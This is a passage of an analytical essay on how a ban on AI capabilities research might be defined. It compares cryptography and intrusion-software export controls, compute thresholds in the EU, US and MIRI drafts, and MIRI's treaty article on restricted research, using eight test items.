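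The government had meanwhile relaxed its export limits in stages. Since 1992 it had readily approved ciphers with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. From the end of 1996 companies could export 56-bit ciphers if they promised to develop systems that would give the authorities access to keys, and two years later the government dropped that condition. Neither key length stayed secure for long. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a purpose-built machine to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The same machine could have found a 40-bit key in a few seconds.

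New rules in January 2000 let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. People could also publish encryption source code online if they told the government where to find it. Since 2021, they haven't had to give this notice for standard cryptography. The current rules still control many encryption products, but they explicitly exclude authentication, digital signatures and data integrity checks. Hash functions and academic papers are generally exempt, as is the combination of the two that Bernstein wanted to publish.

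Officials had stopped trying to keep published cryptography inside the country because online shopping and banking needed strong encryption and foreign companies were already selling it. They still had not found a better way to separate the mathematics of secrecy from that of authentication.

### The reported pause in December 2026

The NSA again took an interest in other people's research when AI models became good at mathematics. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

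In the preceding days, news outlets had reported that the government had tried to stop this research. The NSA wanted both companies to halt the work and to leave any further research to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to the New York Times account that Faisal (2026) summarises in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that Google had also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

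No public account of the request defines the research that was supposed to stop. Read literally, "cryptography research" would include work on the post-quantum standards that the NSA wants everyone to adopt, as well as the lattice cryptography papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. One result in those papers was a new quantum attack on certain mathematical structures related to the ones behind some post-quantum ciphers. Publishing it endangered no one, because the attack would take an astronomical amount of computation.

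The companies stated a boundary of their own, saying they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop "new attacks on widely used cryptography". This fairly specific, function-based definition leaves a student free to ask about a well-known attack or test a homemade cipher. But it applies to what the models will help people do, and the companies did not announce any pause in their own research, which they defended on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Finding a weakness involves the same mathematics whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, so the difference lies in who does the work and whom they tell.

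Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, accepts that researchers should be careful about publishing discoveries that threaten existing systems, but opposes slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that ciphers become trusted by surviving attempts to break them, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

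The episode gives her some support, since two companies found weaknesses independently. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the world would soon find them too, because both companies had unreleased models that few others could match. Her distinction also depends on the weakness being repairable. A new cipher can replace a broken one, and withholding an attack for a few months gives people time to switch. Advocates of a ban on AI capabilities research think a dangerous model can't be repaired in a comparable way, so they want to prevent the discovery as well as the disclosure.

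### The 2013 definition of intrusion software

Export controls on intrusion software began with a narrow target, companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team that sold spyware to governments, some of which used it against journalists and dissidents. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that coordinates export controls, agreed to restrict this trade.

They defined intrusion software as software "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It also had to do at least one of the following:

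1. extract data from the device, or modify data on it
2. change the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions supplied from outside

The members controlled the systems and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, as well as the technology, meaning the technical information, needed to develop it. They did not control intrusion software itself, because a traveller with an infected laptop might then have needed an export licence.

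The second feature describes how many attacks work. Suppose a program sets aside 8 bytes of memory for a user's name, and the next few bytes hold the address where the program continues after reading the name. If the program doesn't check the name's length, a longer name overwrites that address and can send the program to instructions supplied by the attacker. Modern computers have countermeasures that an attacker has to get around, such as placing programs at unpredictable locations in memory.

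A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes a proof of concept, a short demonstration that uses the flaw to make the program do something harmless, such as opening the calculator. This shows the manufacturer that the flaw is real and helps its engineers fix it. But the proof of concept also defeats protective countermeasures and makes the program run instructions supplied from outside, so it is intrusion software. An explanation of how to write it is therefore technology for developing intrusion software.

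Sergey Bratus and other security researchers warned in 2014 that defenders also change the path a running program takes, for example to fix a flaw without switching the computer off. The definition described a technique that both attackers and defenders use, much as the 2021 European list covered every user of statistics.

### Bug reports and testing tools

The Commerce Department published a draft American version in May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Its introduction confirmed some of the researchers' fears, stating that the controls would cover proprietary research on computer vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, as well as penetration-testing tools, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses before criminals do.

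Published research would have needed no licence. But researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it, so reporting a bug responsibly would have required one. A researcher in Texas who wanted to warn a company in Germany would have had to wait for the government's permission or publish the flaw immediately. Because sharing such information with a foreign colleague also counts as an export, an American company might have needed a licence for its own engineers to talk to each other. Google said it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

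Officials had not intended to restrict bug reports. After receiving more than 260 comments, nearly all critical, they withdrew the draft to revise it. In 2016 the United States decided that the international definition was the problem and asked the other members to renegotiate it.

The members agreed on amendments in December 2017. They replaced "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it by "command and control", which describes the system that a spyware operator uses to direct infected devices. A defender's program that merely exchanges data with malware in a laboratory would no longer qualify. They exempted tools that only deliver software updates with the permission of the device's owner. They also exempted technology exchanged for two purposes:

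- **vulnerability disclosure**, which means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it
- **cyber incident response**, which means sharing necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it

The Commerce Department issued its rule in October 2021, put it into effect in March 2022 and published a final version that May. The rule keeps the controls but adds an exception that lets companies export most of the controlled items to most customers without a licence. The exception is much narrower for governments and some other customers in countries that raise security concerns. It does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission.

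| Activity | 2015 draft | Rule in force since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a foreign manufacturer an unpublished proof of concept | Licence needed | Exempt |
| Sharing technical details of an attack with a foreign response team | Licence probably needed | Exempt |
| Selling a penetration-testing tool to a German bank | Licence needed | Allowed under the exception |
| Selling a spyware control system to the police in a country of concern | Licence needed | Licence needed |

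The repaired rule is far better for researchers, but it can still be evaded. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, so a legitimate bug report to a Chinese manufacturer can reach Chinese intelligence before the flaw is fixed. Spyware companies can also operate from countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, is based in Israel, which is not a member but has adopted the group's control lists. In November 2021, the United States restricted exports to NSO by name, which did not require a definition of intrusion software.

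### Matrix routines and convergence proofs

The faster matrix routine in item 4 and the convergence proof in item 5 raise the same problem as Snefru. A law against research "with the capability of" making frontier models cheaper to train would clearly cover the routine and might cover the proof.

A legislator could copy the treatment of hash functions and exempt all general numerical methods, which would protect the programmer and the mathematician. But an AI company could take an exempt method and add the missing part in private, as Bernstein did with 15 lines of code. How much this matters depends on the size of the missing part, which was small for the polynomials in *The Polar Express* and much larger for Muon itself.

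The alternative is to look at purpose, as courts already do when intent is an element of a crime. A rule could cover only matrix routines specially designed for training frontier models. The code might not reveal that purpose, but other evidence could. If a programmer tests a routine only on matrices with the dimensions of a particular language model, and is paid by the company that trains that model, the programmer would have difficulty claiming that the routine was meant for bridge design. The routine would be much harder to classify if the programmer also tested it on bridge and weather models. Item 5 is simpler, because most convergence proofs have no specific application and a purpose test would not cover them.

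Officials can also consider the recipient, as they do with bug reports. A programmer could send the routine freely to a weather centre but would need permission to send it to a frontier AI company. This works for private exchanges but fails once the programmer publishes the routine, because the AI company can then download it.

The revised rules show that a government can control a use of computer science without stopping the research around it. Cryptographers can publish new ciphers, and security researchers can report flaws across borders, while some sales of encryption products and spyware systems still need a licence. Neither revision required officials to list every harmless algorithm. But more than eight years passed between the definition of intrusion software and the American rule, and the process relied heavily on researchers explaining what they did.

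Both repairs also let published knowledge circulate. That was acceptable for spyware, because the main aim was to stop companies from selling finished systems to abusive governments. A research ban has to stop people from discovering or sharing the methods. It could therefore model its exemptions for items 4 and 5 on those for authentication and bug reports, but it could not adopt the freedom to publish.

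## Limits set by the amount of computation

A programmer's purpose can be hard to establish, but an inspector can estimate how much arithmetic a computer has done. A ban defined by the amount of computation leaves people free to publish, teach and test any method, and restricts only computations too large for most organisations to afford. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft treaty, would, as its main provision, ban developing AI systems with more than a set amount of computation.

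Most of the test items require so much less computation than any likely limit that their legal classification no longer matters. If the hospital statistician in item 1 has 50 measurements for each of 100,000 patients, computing the gradient once takes about 20 million operations, and a hundred steps take about $2\times10^9$. A Kalman filter that tracks one aircraft might perform 100,000 operations a second, and at that rate would need about three billion years to reach $10^{22}$ operations. The programmer in item 4 could multiply two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices five billion times before reaching the same number. The convergence proof in item 5 needs no computation.

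### Thresholds in the draft agreement and in current law

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above $10^{23}$ FLOP. For a run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, the developer would have to submit the code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission.

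Training a model with 17 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about $10^{24}$ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is well below the frontier. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts DeepSeek-R1's training at about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP and the cost of a run at the limit at around a million dollars.

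MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late. A developer can estimate the computation used in training in advance, and outsiders can check the estimate by monitoring the chips. However, computation is only a rough guide to danger. MIRI says nobody knows how much it would take to train a superintelligence, and describes its limit as a gamble that $10^{24}$ FLOP is not enough with the methods and data available when the agreement starts.

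Governments already use thresholds of this kind, though only to decide which developers have extra duties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* identifies the threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the first in force. The order required companies to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, and President Trump revoked it when he returned to office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, use the same number.

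| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | $10^{22}$ | Advance approval and monitoring |
| MIRI's draft agreement, post-training | $10^{23}$ | Ban |
| MIRI's draft agreement, any training run | $10^{24}$ | Ban |
| EU guidelines | $10^{23}$, for models that generate language, images or video | Documentation and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Presumption of "systemic risk", with safety duties |
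| California and New York | $10^{26}$ | Safety and reporting duties for large developers |

The EU's rules on general-purpose AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act that summer, postponed many other duties but left these rules in place.

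The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission must adjust the $10^{25}$ threshold when technology requires it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had asked for an update and the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

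That would be an argument for raising the threshold if the aim is to regulate only the most advanced models. A ban is meant to prevent dangerous models from being built, so its threshold would have to fall as methods improve.

### From chips to days

The time needed to reach a threshold of $C$ FLOP is

$$T=\frac{C}{N\,H\,U}$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $H$ is the number of operations each can perform in a second, and $U$ is the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice. An H100 can perform $9.9\times10^{14}$ 16-bit operations a second, so 16 of them can perform about $1.58\times10^{16}$. At full use they reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in 7.3 days and $10^{24}$ in about 730 days.

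Sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. They wanted a limit high enough that ordinary people would not break it by accident, but low enough to obstruct dangerous AI work. The chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. To break the ban secretly, an owner would have to run them for two years at full speed, or four years at half speed. But H100s can work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use for training, so an 8-bit run at full speed would reach the computation limit in a year.

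Climate scientists and physicists run long simulations on exascale supercomputers, which perform $10^{18}$ operations a second. At that speed, a machine reaches $10^{24}$ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Scientific programs usually run well below the machine's top speed, but a large project could still pass the limit without involving any AI.

The agreement counts the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. This could make the problem worse because many simulations use 64-bit numbers. If one 64-bit operation counts as four 16-bit ones, the supercomputer reaches the limit in three days.

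A limit based only on the amount of computation would therefore restrict weather and physics research. To spare that research, the limit has to apply only to training runs, which someone has to define.

### The legal definition of a training run

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" using gradient-based methods or other forms of search or learning. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same words. Both texts define AI as any computational system whose tasks require cognition, planning or learning, or involve "taking actions in physical, social or cyber domains". The definition also covers systems that work "under varying and unpredictable conditions" or learn from experience.

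The meteorologists' forecasting system in item 3 could easily count as AI under this definition, because forecasting takes cognition when a person does it and few conditions are more varying and unpredictable than the weather. Data assimilation also optimizes an estimate of the atmosphere's starting state by following a gradient. The meteorologists are spared because a parenthesis defines parameters as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network". The starting state doesn't fit that description, and a conventional weather model has no neural network.

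The parenthesis also creates a gap, because a future system that learned without a neural network would have no parameters in this sense, and training it would not be a training run. Scher and colleagues say their definition of AI has to cover more than language models, because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to look for a different route to superintelligence. A court could close this gap by treating the neural network as just an example. But then meteorologists who use the adjoint method to estimate uncertain constants in a weather model would be optimizing parameters too, and a large enough project might be illegal.

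Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of AI is "possibly too broad" and needs refining to exclude things like spellcheckers. That would be a serious defect in a topic-based ban. Under a limit on computation, a spellchecker trained with less than $10^{22}$ FLOP needs no permission whether or not it counts as AI, so only people planning very large computations have to worry about the definition.

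Some meteorologists would need approval to train their models. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather, for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. If the chips ran at full speed, that took about $2\times10^{22}$ operations, enough to need approval. Scher and colleagues would let the agreement's technical body authorise exceptions for safe activities, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and that body could add weather forecasting. But forecasters would then depend on an exemption, much as researchers did under the export rules.

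The European Commission avoids this problem by considering both how much computation trained a model and what the model can do. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) presume that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Models trained only to predict weather or simulate physics are outside the rules even at $10^{24}$ FLOP, as are models that can only play chess or transcribe speech. The guidelines allow exceptions because a model can be more or less general than its training computation and outputs suggest.

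A ban could use the same combination, which would spare GraphCast without a special exemption. Its effect on other models would be less certain, because officials can't fully test how general a model is until a developer has trained it.

### Which operations count

A developer can also try to stay below the threshold by leaving part of the work out of its count. The EU's $10^{25}$ threshold applies to the cumulative computation behind a model. If a company generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the computation for all 100. Its total only has to be accurate to within 30%, since much of it is an estimate.

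The MIRI definition does not specify whether successive runs on one model are counted together. A company could argue that a hundred runs of just under $10^{22}$ FLOP each need no approval, although they total nearly $10^{24}$. The chip rules would limit this, because the hundred runs would take two years on 16 unmonitored H100s, and inspectors would be watching any larger cluster.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is harder to control with a computation limit. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger language model's performance with about 3% of its training computation. The European guidelines don't require a company to count the computation that trained the larger model. Under the MIRI agreement, people could keep using models made before it took effect, so a small, legal training run might still benefit from an earlier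 run far above the limit.

The guidelines also exclude computation that helps only "through lessons learnt by humans". One of their examples is exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. The team in item 6 could therefore use any amount of computation to invent its architecture without adding to the total for the model built on it. This exclusion is reasonable in a law about finished models, but in a ban on capabilities research it would exempt the main target.

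The MIRI agreement would treat each of the team's experiments as a separate training run, so its effect on the research would depend on how large each experiment has to be.

### Barnett's 36 innovations

Barnett catalogued 36 innovations from two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including methods they inherited from earlier versions. For each innovation, he added up the computation used to train every model for the original paper. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips where he could. When a paper left out a number, he sometimes got it from its authors.

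The experiments in the transformer paper, for example, took about $4\times10^{19}$ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Together, the chips were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Sixteen H100s at full use could repeat the experiments in about 42 minutes.

Nine of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most are faster ways to do mathematically equivalent calculations, so a researcher can check the result without training a whole model. These innovations may still need many chips for a short time, because a method for coordinating thousands of chips is hard to test on one.

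A cap at the computation used to train GPT-2, roughly $2\times10^{21}$ FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations Barnett studied. Capping hardware at the speed of eight H100s would have had about the same effect. Barnett concluded that limits on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His figures suggest that the thresholds in the MIRI agreement would be even less effective, because they are higher and apply to single runs. The most demanding of the 36 innovations, a method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took $3.85\times10^{23}$ FLOP across all its experiments, so every experiment in the catalogue was below the $10^{24}$ limit. For 24 of the innovations, the total was below $10^{22}$, so none of their runs would have needed approval.

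The limit on unmonitored chips would have affected different work. Barnett gives hardware figures for 23 innovations, eight of which used more computing power than 16 H100s provide. Seven of those eight are techniques for training on many chips. Inspectors would therefore have a better chance of noticing research like item 7, the method for training across distant clusters. But a team could test much of that method with small models, and Barnett lists the computation needed for distributed-training research as a question for future work.

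The amount of computation used to develop new methods is also growing. Among innovations that used a significant amount, it rose by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the computing power of the hardware rose by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). Computing power per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips do not explain the whole increase. If these trends continue until 2028, the median innovation in this group will take $10^{24}$ FLOP in total and use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow progress.

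### How far the catalogue can be trusted

Barnett counted only published experiments. Researchers may have used much more computation on failed attempts, so his totals are a lower bound on what they used. They could still have needed less than those totals, because people with less computation available would probably run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. A cap might also push researchers towards methods that suit small models. Both responses would make a cap less effective than his count suggests.

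Other gaps in the data could skew the results in either direction. The catalogue leaves out the earlier research behind each innovation and whatever companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. It also favours the two developers' own work; for example, DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3.

The study covers only pretraining, so it gives no direct evidence about item 8, the reinforcement-learning recipe. Barnett notes that developers had usually spent much less on post-training than on pretraining, and that post-training experiments might also be cheaper. But he warned in 2025 that this could change as companies spent more on reinforcement learning.

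A commenter on the blog post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* raises a more basic objection to retrospective studies that seem to show how little computation new algorithms needed. The commenter argues that most of the clever ideas would never have appeared without cheap computation, because researchers find them by trial and error and then describe the process more neatly in the paper. The objection also applies to Barnett's count. A transformer experiment fits easily under the cap, but the transformer's inventors chose that design after years in which many people had tried alternatives on increasingly fast chips.

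This is a good reason to think a strict limit on everyone's total computation would slow research, but a much weaker reason to think a limit on individual training runs would, since a laboratory could still make thousands of small attempts.

### Testing new methods at scale

A stronger reply from defenders of scale limits is that an idea is not much use until it works in a large model. For example, the Moonshot team had to train Moonlight, with about $10^{23}$ FLOP, to show that a modified version of Muon worked in larger models. That run was below the $10^{24}$ limit but would have needed approval under the MIRI agreement.

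Under the agreement, training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP could use only techniques on an official list, the AI Technique Whitelist. MIRI expects the list to cover methods that existed when the agreement took effect, so the appearance of a newer one would be evidence of illegal research. If the agreement had started before Muon appeared, inspectors would probably have refused to let Moonshot test it at that scale.

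The whitelist reverses a topic-based definition by naming the techniques that are allowed. New inventions made the European and American lists outdated, but officials writing a whitelist don't have to anticipate them. The whitelist also doesn't affect the statistician, who uses too little computation to be covered. But a weather forecaster who wanted to train a model like GraphCast with a new architecture would need approval for either the architecture or the project.

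The combination would give a ban some control over item 6. A team could invent an architecture and test it in small runs, but could not legally confirm that its advantage holds in a large one. The same applies to item 8 if a large run is needed to show the recipe's value. Neither rule would stop the team from publishing a promising small-scale result, and a developer willing to break the ban could risk using it.

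### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

If small-scale research continues, a fixed computation threshold gradually allows more capable models. The important rate is what MIRI calls catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to match an earlier model's ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three similar estimates of efficiency gains: Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed halves every eight months, another research group estimates a gain of about 3 times a year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses about 4 times a year.

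More recent data suggest a faster rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the effects of post-training. For a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of performance on several tests, it picks out each model that reached the score with less training computation than any earlier model. A line through these models shows how quickly the requirement fell. If the lowest requirement drops tenfold in nine months, the annual factor is $10^{12/9}$, or about 22.

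Repeating this for different scores gives a median of 16 times a year. An average weighted toward the scores the author considers most informative is about 60. The post's forecast for the following year is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, it falls a hundredfold in $\ln 100/\ln g$ years. Someone could then use $10^{24}$ FLOP to train a model that would have taken $10^{26}$ at the start, or use $10^{22}$, without permission, to match what had been the largest legal model.

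| Estimate | Annual factor | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' assumption | 3 | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 2.0 years |
| MIRI's median for 2023–2025 | 16 | 1.7 years |
| MIRI's forecast | 20 | 1.5 years |
| MIRI's weighted average | 60 | 1.1 years |

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the result an overestimate, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests and to reason at length before answering. The author replied that training a model to reason is itself algorithmic progress, but conceded that the comparison may be unfair if the newer model uses far more computation to answer each question.

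Epoch AI has similar doubts about the whole field. The uncertainty ranges in the estimates it reviewed run from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and the line-fitting method sometimes relies on so few models that it produces absurd results, such as 30,000. Epoch AI gets a more modest gain of 2 to 5 times a year by comparing individual models. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

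These rates also come from a period when companies could run ever larger experiments, and some innovations bring bigger gains in bigger training runs, so progress under a cap would probably be slower. Even at 3 times a year, though, the limit would lose most of its effect within a few years.

### Lowering the threshold

Regulators could respond by lowering the limit. Under the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body could do this immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it. This procedure is much faster than the European debate over $10^{25}$. Officials would also learn something about the rate of progress from monitoring medium-sized runs, which would help them choose a new limit.

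But a lower threshold covers more people. If methods improve tenfold a year, officials who want the $10^{22}$ FLOP threshold to keep matching the same level of ability would have to lower it to $10^{19}$ FLOP after three years, which a single H100 can reach in under three hours. If methods improve threefold a year, it would be about $3.7\times10^{20}$ FLOP, or a little over four days on one H100.

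A biologist training a network to recognise cells under a microscope might then need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The vague definition of AI, which hardly mattered at $10^{22}$, would affect ordinary research. Enforcement would also become harder, because inspectors would have to find individual chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. Article VIII of their agreement therefore restricts some research directly, however little computation it uses.

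## The research ban in MIRI's two draft treaties

Article VIII has two versions that define the forbidden research quite differently. The older one is in a draft treaty that MIRI's technical governance team wrote to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* adds notes and precedents, and the drafters admit there that they are not well versed in international law. The newer version is in the agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025.

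MIRI has kept the newer approach. Its May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement quotes the newer wording on training methods. Scher and colleagues also published the agreement in a conference's proceedings that July, with an abstract that still limits the ban to research that "advances toward artificial superintelligence or endangers the agreement's verifiability".

### Clause by clause

Both drafts create a category called Restricted Research. An international office divides it into Controlled Research, which governments must monitor, and Banned Research, which they must prevent. The November draft uses "prohibited" instead of "Banned".

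| Subject | Book draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| General condition | None: research in any listed category counts | The research would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification |
| Training methods | Any improvement to the "methods used to create frontier models" that would raise capabilities or efficiency | Improvements for general-purpose systems that would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed |
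| Distributed training | All distributed or decentralized methods, and methods optimized for consumer hardware | Methods that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that target the computation limits specifically |
| Other kinds of AI | All research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning | Only research that meets the general condition |
| Chips | Better ways to make AI chips, and better designs for them | The same |
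| Specific applications | No exemption | Exempt, if the work does not advance general cognitive abilities |

ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, which both drafts define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

The book draft restricts research partly by topic. Research on distributed training counts as Restricted however little it advances AI, because MIRI's *Article VIII* mentions the frontier of AI capabilities only to state the purpose of its list of restricted research. Scher and colleagues made advancing that frontier a condition for restriction. Their draft restricts research mostly by function, so the same research may be legal or illegal depending on how much it would help someone build a superintelligence.

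### Methods that AI companies borrow

In the book draft, the scope of the research ban depends mostly on the phrase "methods used to create frontier models". MIRI's *Article II* defines it to include architectures, optimizers, tokenizer methods, data selection and generation, training algorithms, and parallelism strategies (ways to divide a computation among many chips). The list is open-ended, but the definition excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting (choosing the instructions a user gives a model).

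This definition depends on which methods AI companies happen to use. In 2023, a mathematician who improved the Newton-Schulz iteration for simulations of quarks would have had no connection with frontier models. Developers have since trained very large models with Muon, which runs that iteration at every step, so the same work would now improve a method used to create frontier models. The Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure for adjusting census tables changed status in the same way when DeepSeek put it into an architecture. Each time a company borrows a method, the ban expands into another field, and if the company keeps its choice secret, researchers there may not know.

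An improvement also has to help AI before it counts, but the book draft sets no minimum. A 1% saving in the cost of developing, deploying or using AI would be enough.

Including data makes the ban more effective if Patel and Han are right about how much progress comes from data, but it also makes the ban wider. For example, a librarian who finds a better way to remove duplicate pages from a web archive has improved a method of data curation.

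The exclusion for prompting protects ordinary users, who might otherwise do Restricted Research by finding a better way to phrase a question. But it also leaves out ways to make a trained model more capable without changing its parameters, such as having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the most common answer. MIRI writes in the notes that the ban needs to cover advances in inference (running a trained model) as well as in training, but this definition omits many advances in inference. The November draft's general condition could cover them if their effect were large enough.

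The book draft treats AI that doesn't use machine learning more harshly than AI that does. Suppose a researcher invents a better search procedure for planning delivery routes. Under the draft's broad definition of AI, that could count as research into a paradigm beyond machine learning, which would make it Restricted. A colleague who trained a small neural network for the same job, using existing methods, could continue. MIRI covers other paradigms because limits on chips might not restrain them, but the November draft addresses that concern with less harm to other research. It covers another paradigm only if the research seems likely to lead toward superintelligence, and its notes suggest candidates including brain-inspired AI and fast genetic algorithms.

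### Distributed training in hospitals

The book draft's clause on distributed training covers a method that hospitals use to protect their patients' privacy. Several hospitals may want to train one model on all their records without showing them to each other. In federated averaging, every hospital starts with the same parameters and takes, say, 500 gradient steps using only its own records. Hospital $i$ ends up with parameters $w_i$ and sends those to a central computer, which combines them:

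$$w_{\text{new}}=\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\,w_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of patients at hospital $i$, and $n$ is the total. If a hospital with 3,000 patients arrives at 0.2 for some parameter and a hospital with 1,000 patients arrives at 0.6, the new value is $0.75\times0.2+0.25\times0.6=0.3$. The hospitals then start again from the combined parameters.

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023 for training language models on poorly connected computers, is a variant of federated averaging. The computers exchange numbers once every 500 steps instead of at every step, so an ordinary internet connection may be fast enough. The team in item 7 also needs this for its distant clusters.

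The book draft restricts both uses. The November draft would exempt the hospitals' project as medical research, which is a clear improvement. But if the hospitals found a much better way to combine their parameters, an AI developer could try it on a language model. An official would then have to decide whether the method "would enable ASI development outside of monitored facilities", and the answer depends on what other people might do with it.

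### Small improvements and the November draft

The November draft also spares much of the numerical analysis that the book draft would restrict. For example, the book draft would cover the polynomials in *The Polar Express* because they improve an optimizer, but the November draft would spare them because their gain is too small to be called dramatic.

The trouble is that small gains multiply. If twelve separate improvements each divide the computation needed for training by 1.1, together they divide it by

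$$1.1^{12}\approx3.1$$

Together, the twelve improvements equal a full year of progress at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, though none of them is dramatic. They call this kind of progress a "fast grind" and put it first among their reasons for restricting research, but their treaty article, read narrowly, would allow it to continue.

The notes to the later draft describe a broader ban than its article does. In them, MIRI says the ban must extend to "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", as well as research that might make AIs more capable. The same sentence appears in the notes to the earlier book draft, where it matched the article, but MIRI then narrowed the article and kept the note. The difference is large, because a convergence proof or a faster matrix routine *might* make AIs more efficient to train.

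If governments adopted the agreement with its notes, courts would probably start with the ordinary meaning of the article, as they usually do with treaties. They could turn to the drafting history for ambiguous words, such as "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically". MIRI could remove the contradiction by deleting one sentence, but that wouldn't settle which small improvements the ban should allow.

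### The eight test items

The table shows which items would count as Restricted Research. They would not necessarily be illegal, since officials could classify them as Controlled.

| Test item | Book draft | November article alone | November article with its notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Logistic regression | Spared | Spared | Spared |
| 2. Kalman filter | Unclear | Spared | Spared |
| 3. Data assimilation | Unclear | Spared | Spared |
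| 4. Faster matrix routine | Restricted | Probably spared | Restricted |
| 5. Convergence proof | Probably restricted | Probably spared | Possibly restricted |
| 6. More efficient architecture | Restricted | Restricted if the saving is dramatic | Restricted |
| 7. Training across distant clusters | Restricted | Probably restricted | Restricted |
| 8. General reinforcement-learning recipe | Restricted | Restricted if the gain is significant | Restricted |

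The statistician in item 1 is safe under both drafts because fitting a model with an existing method doesn't improve the method.

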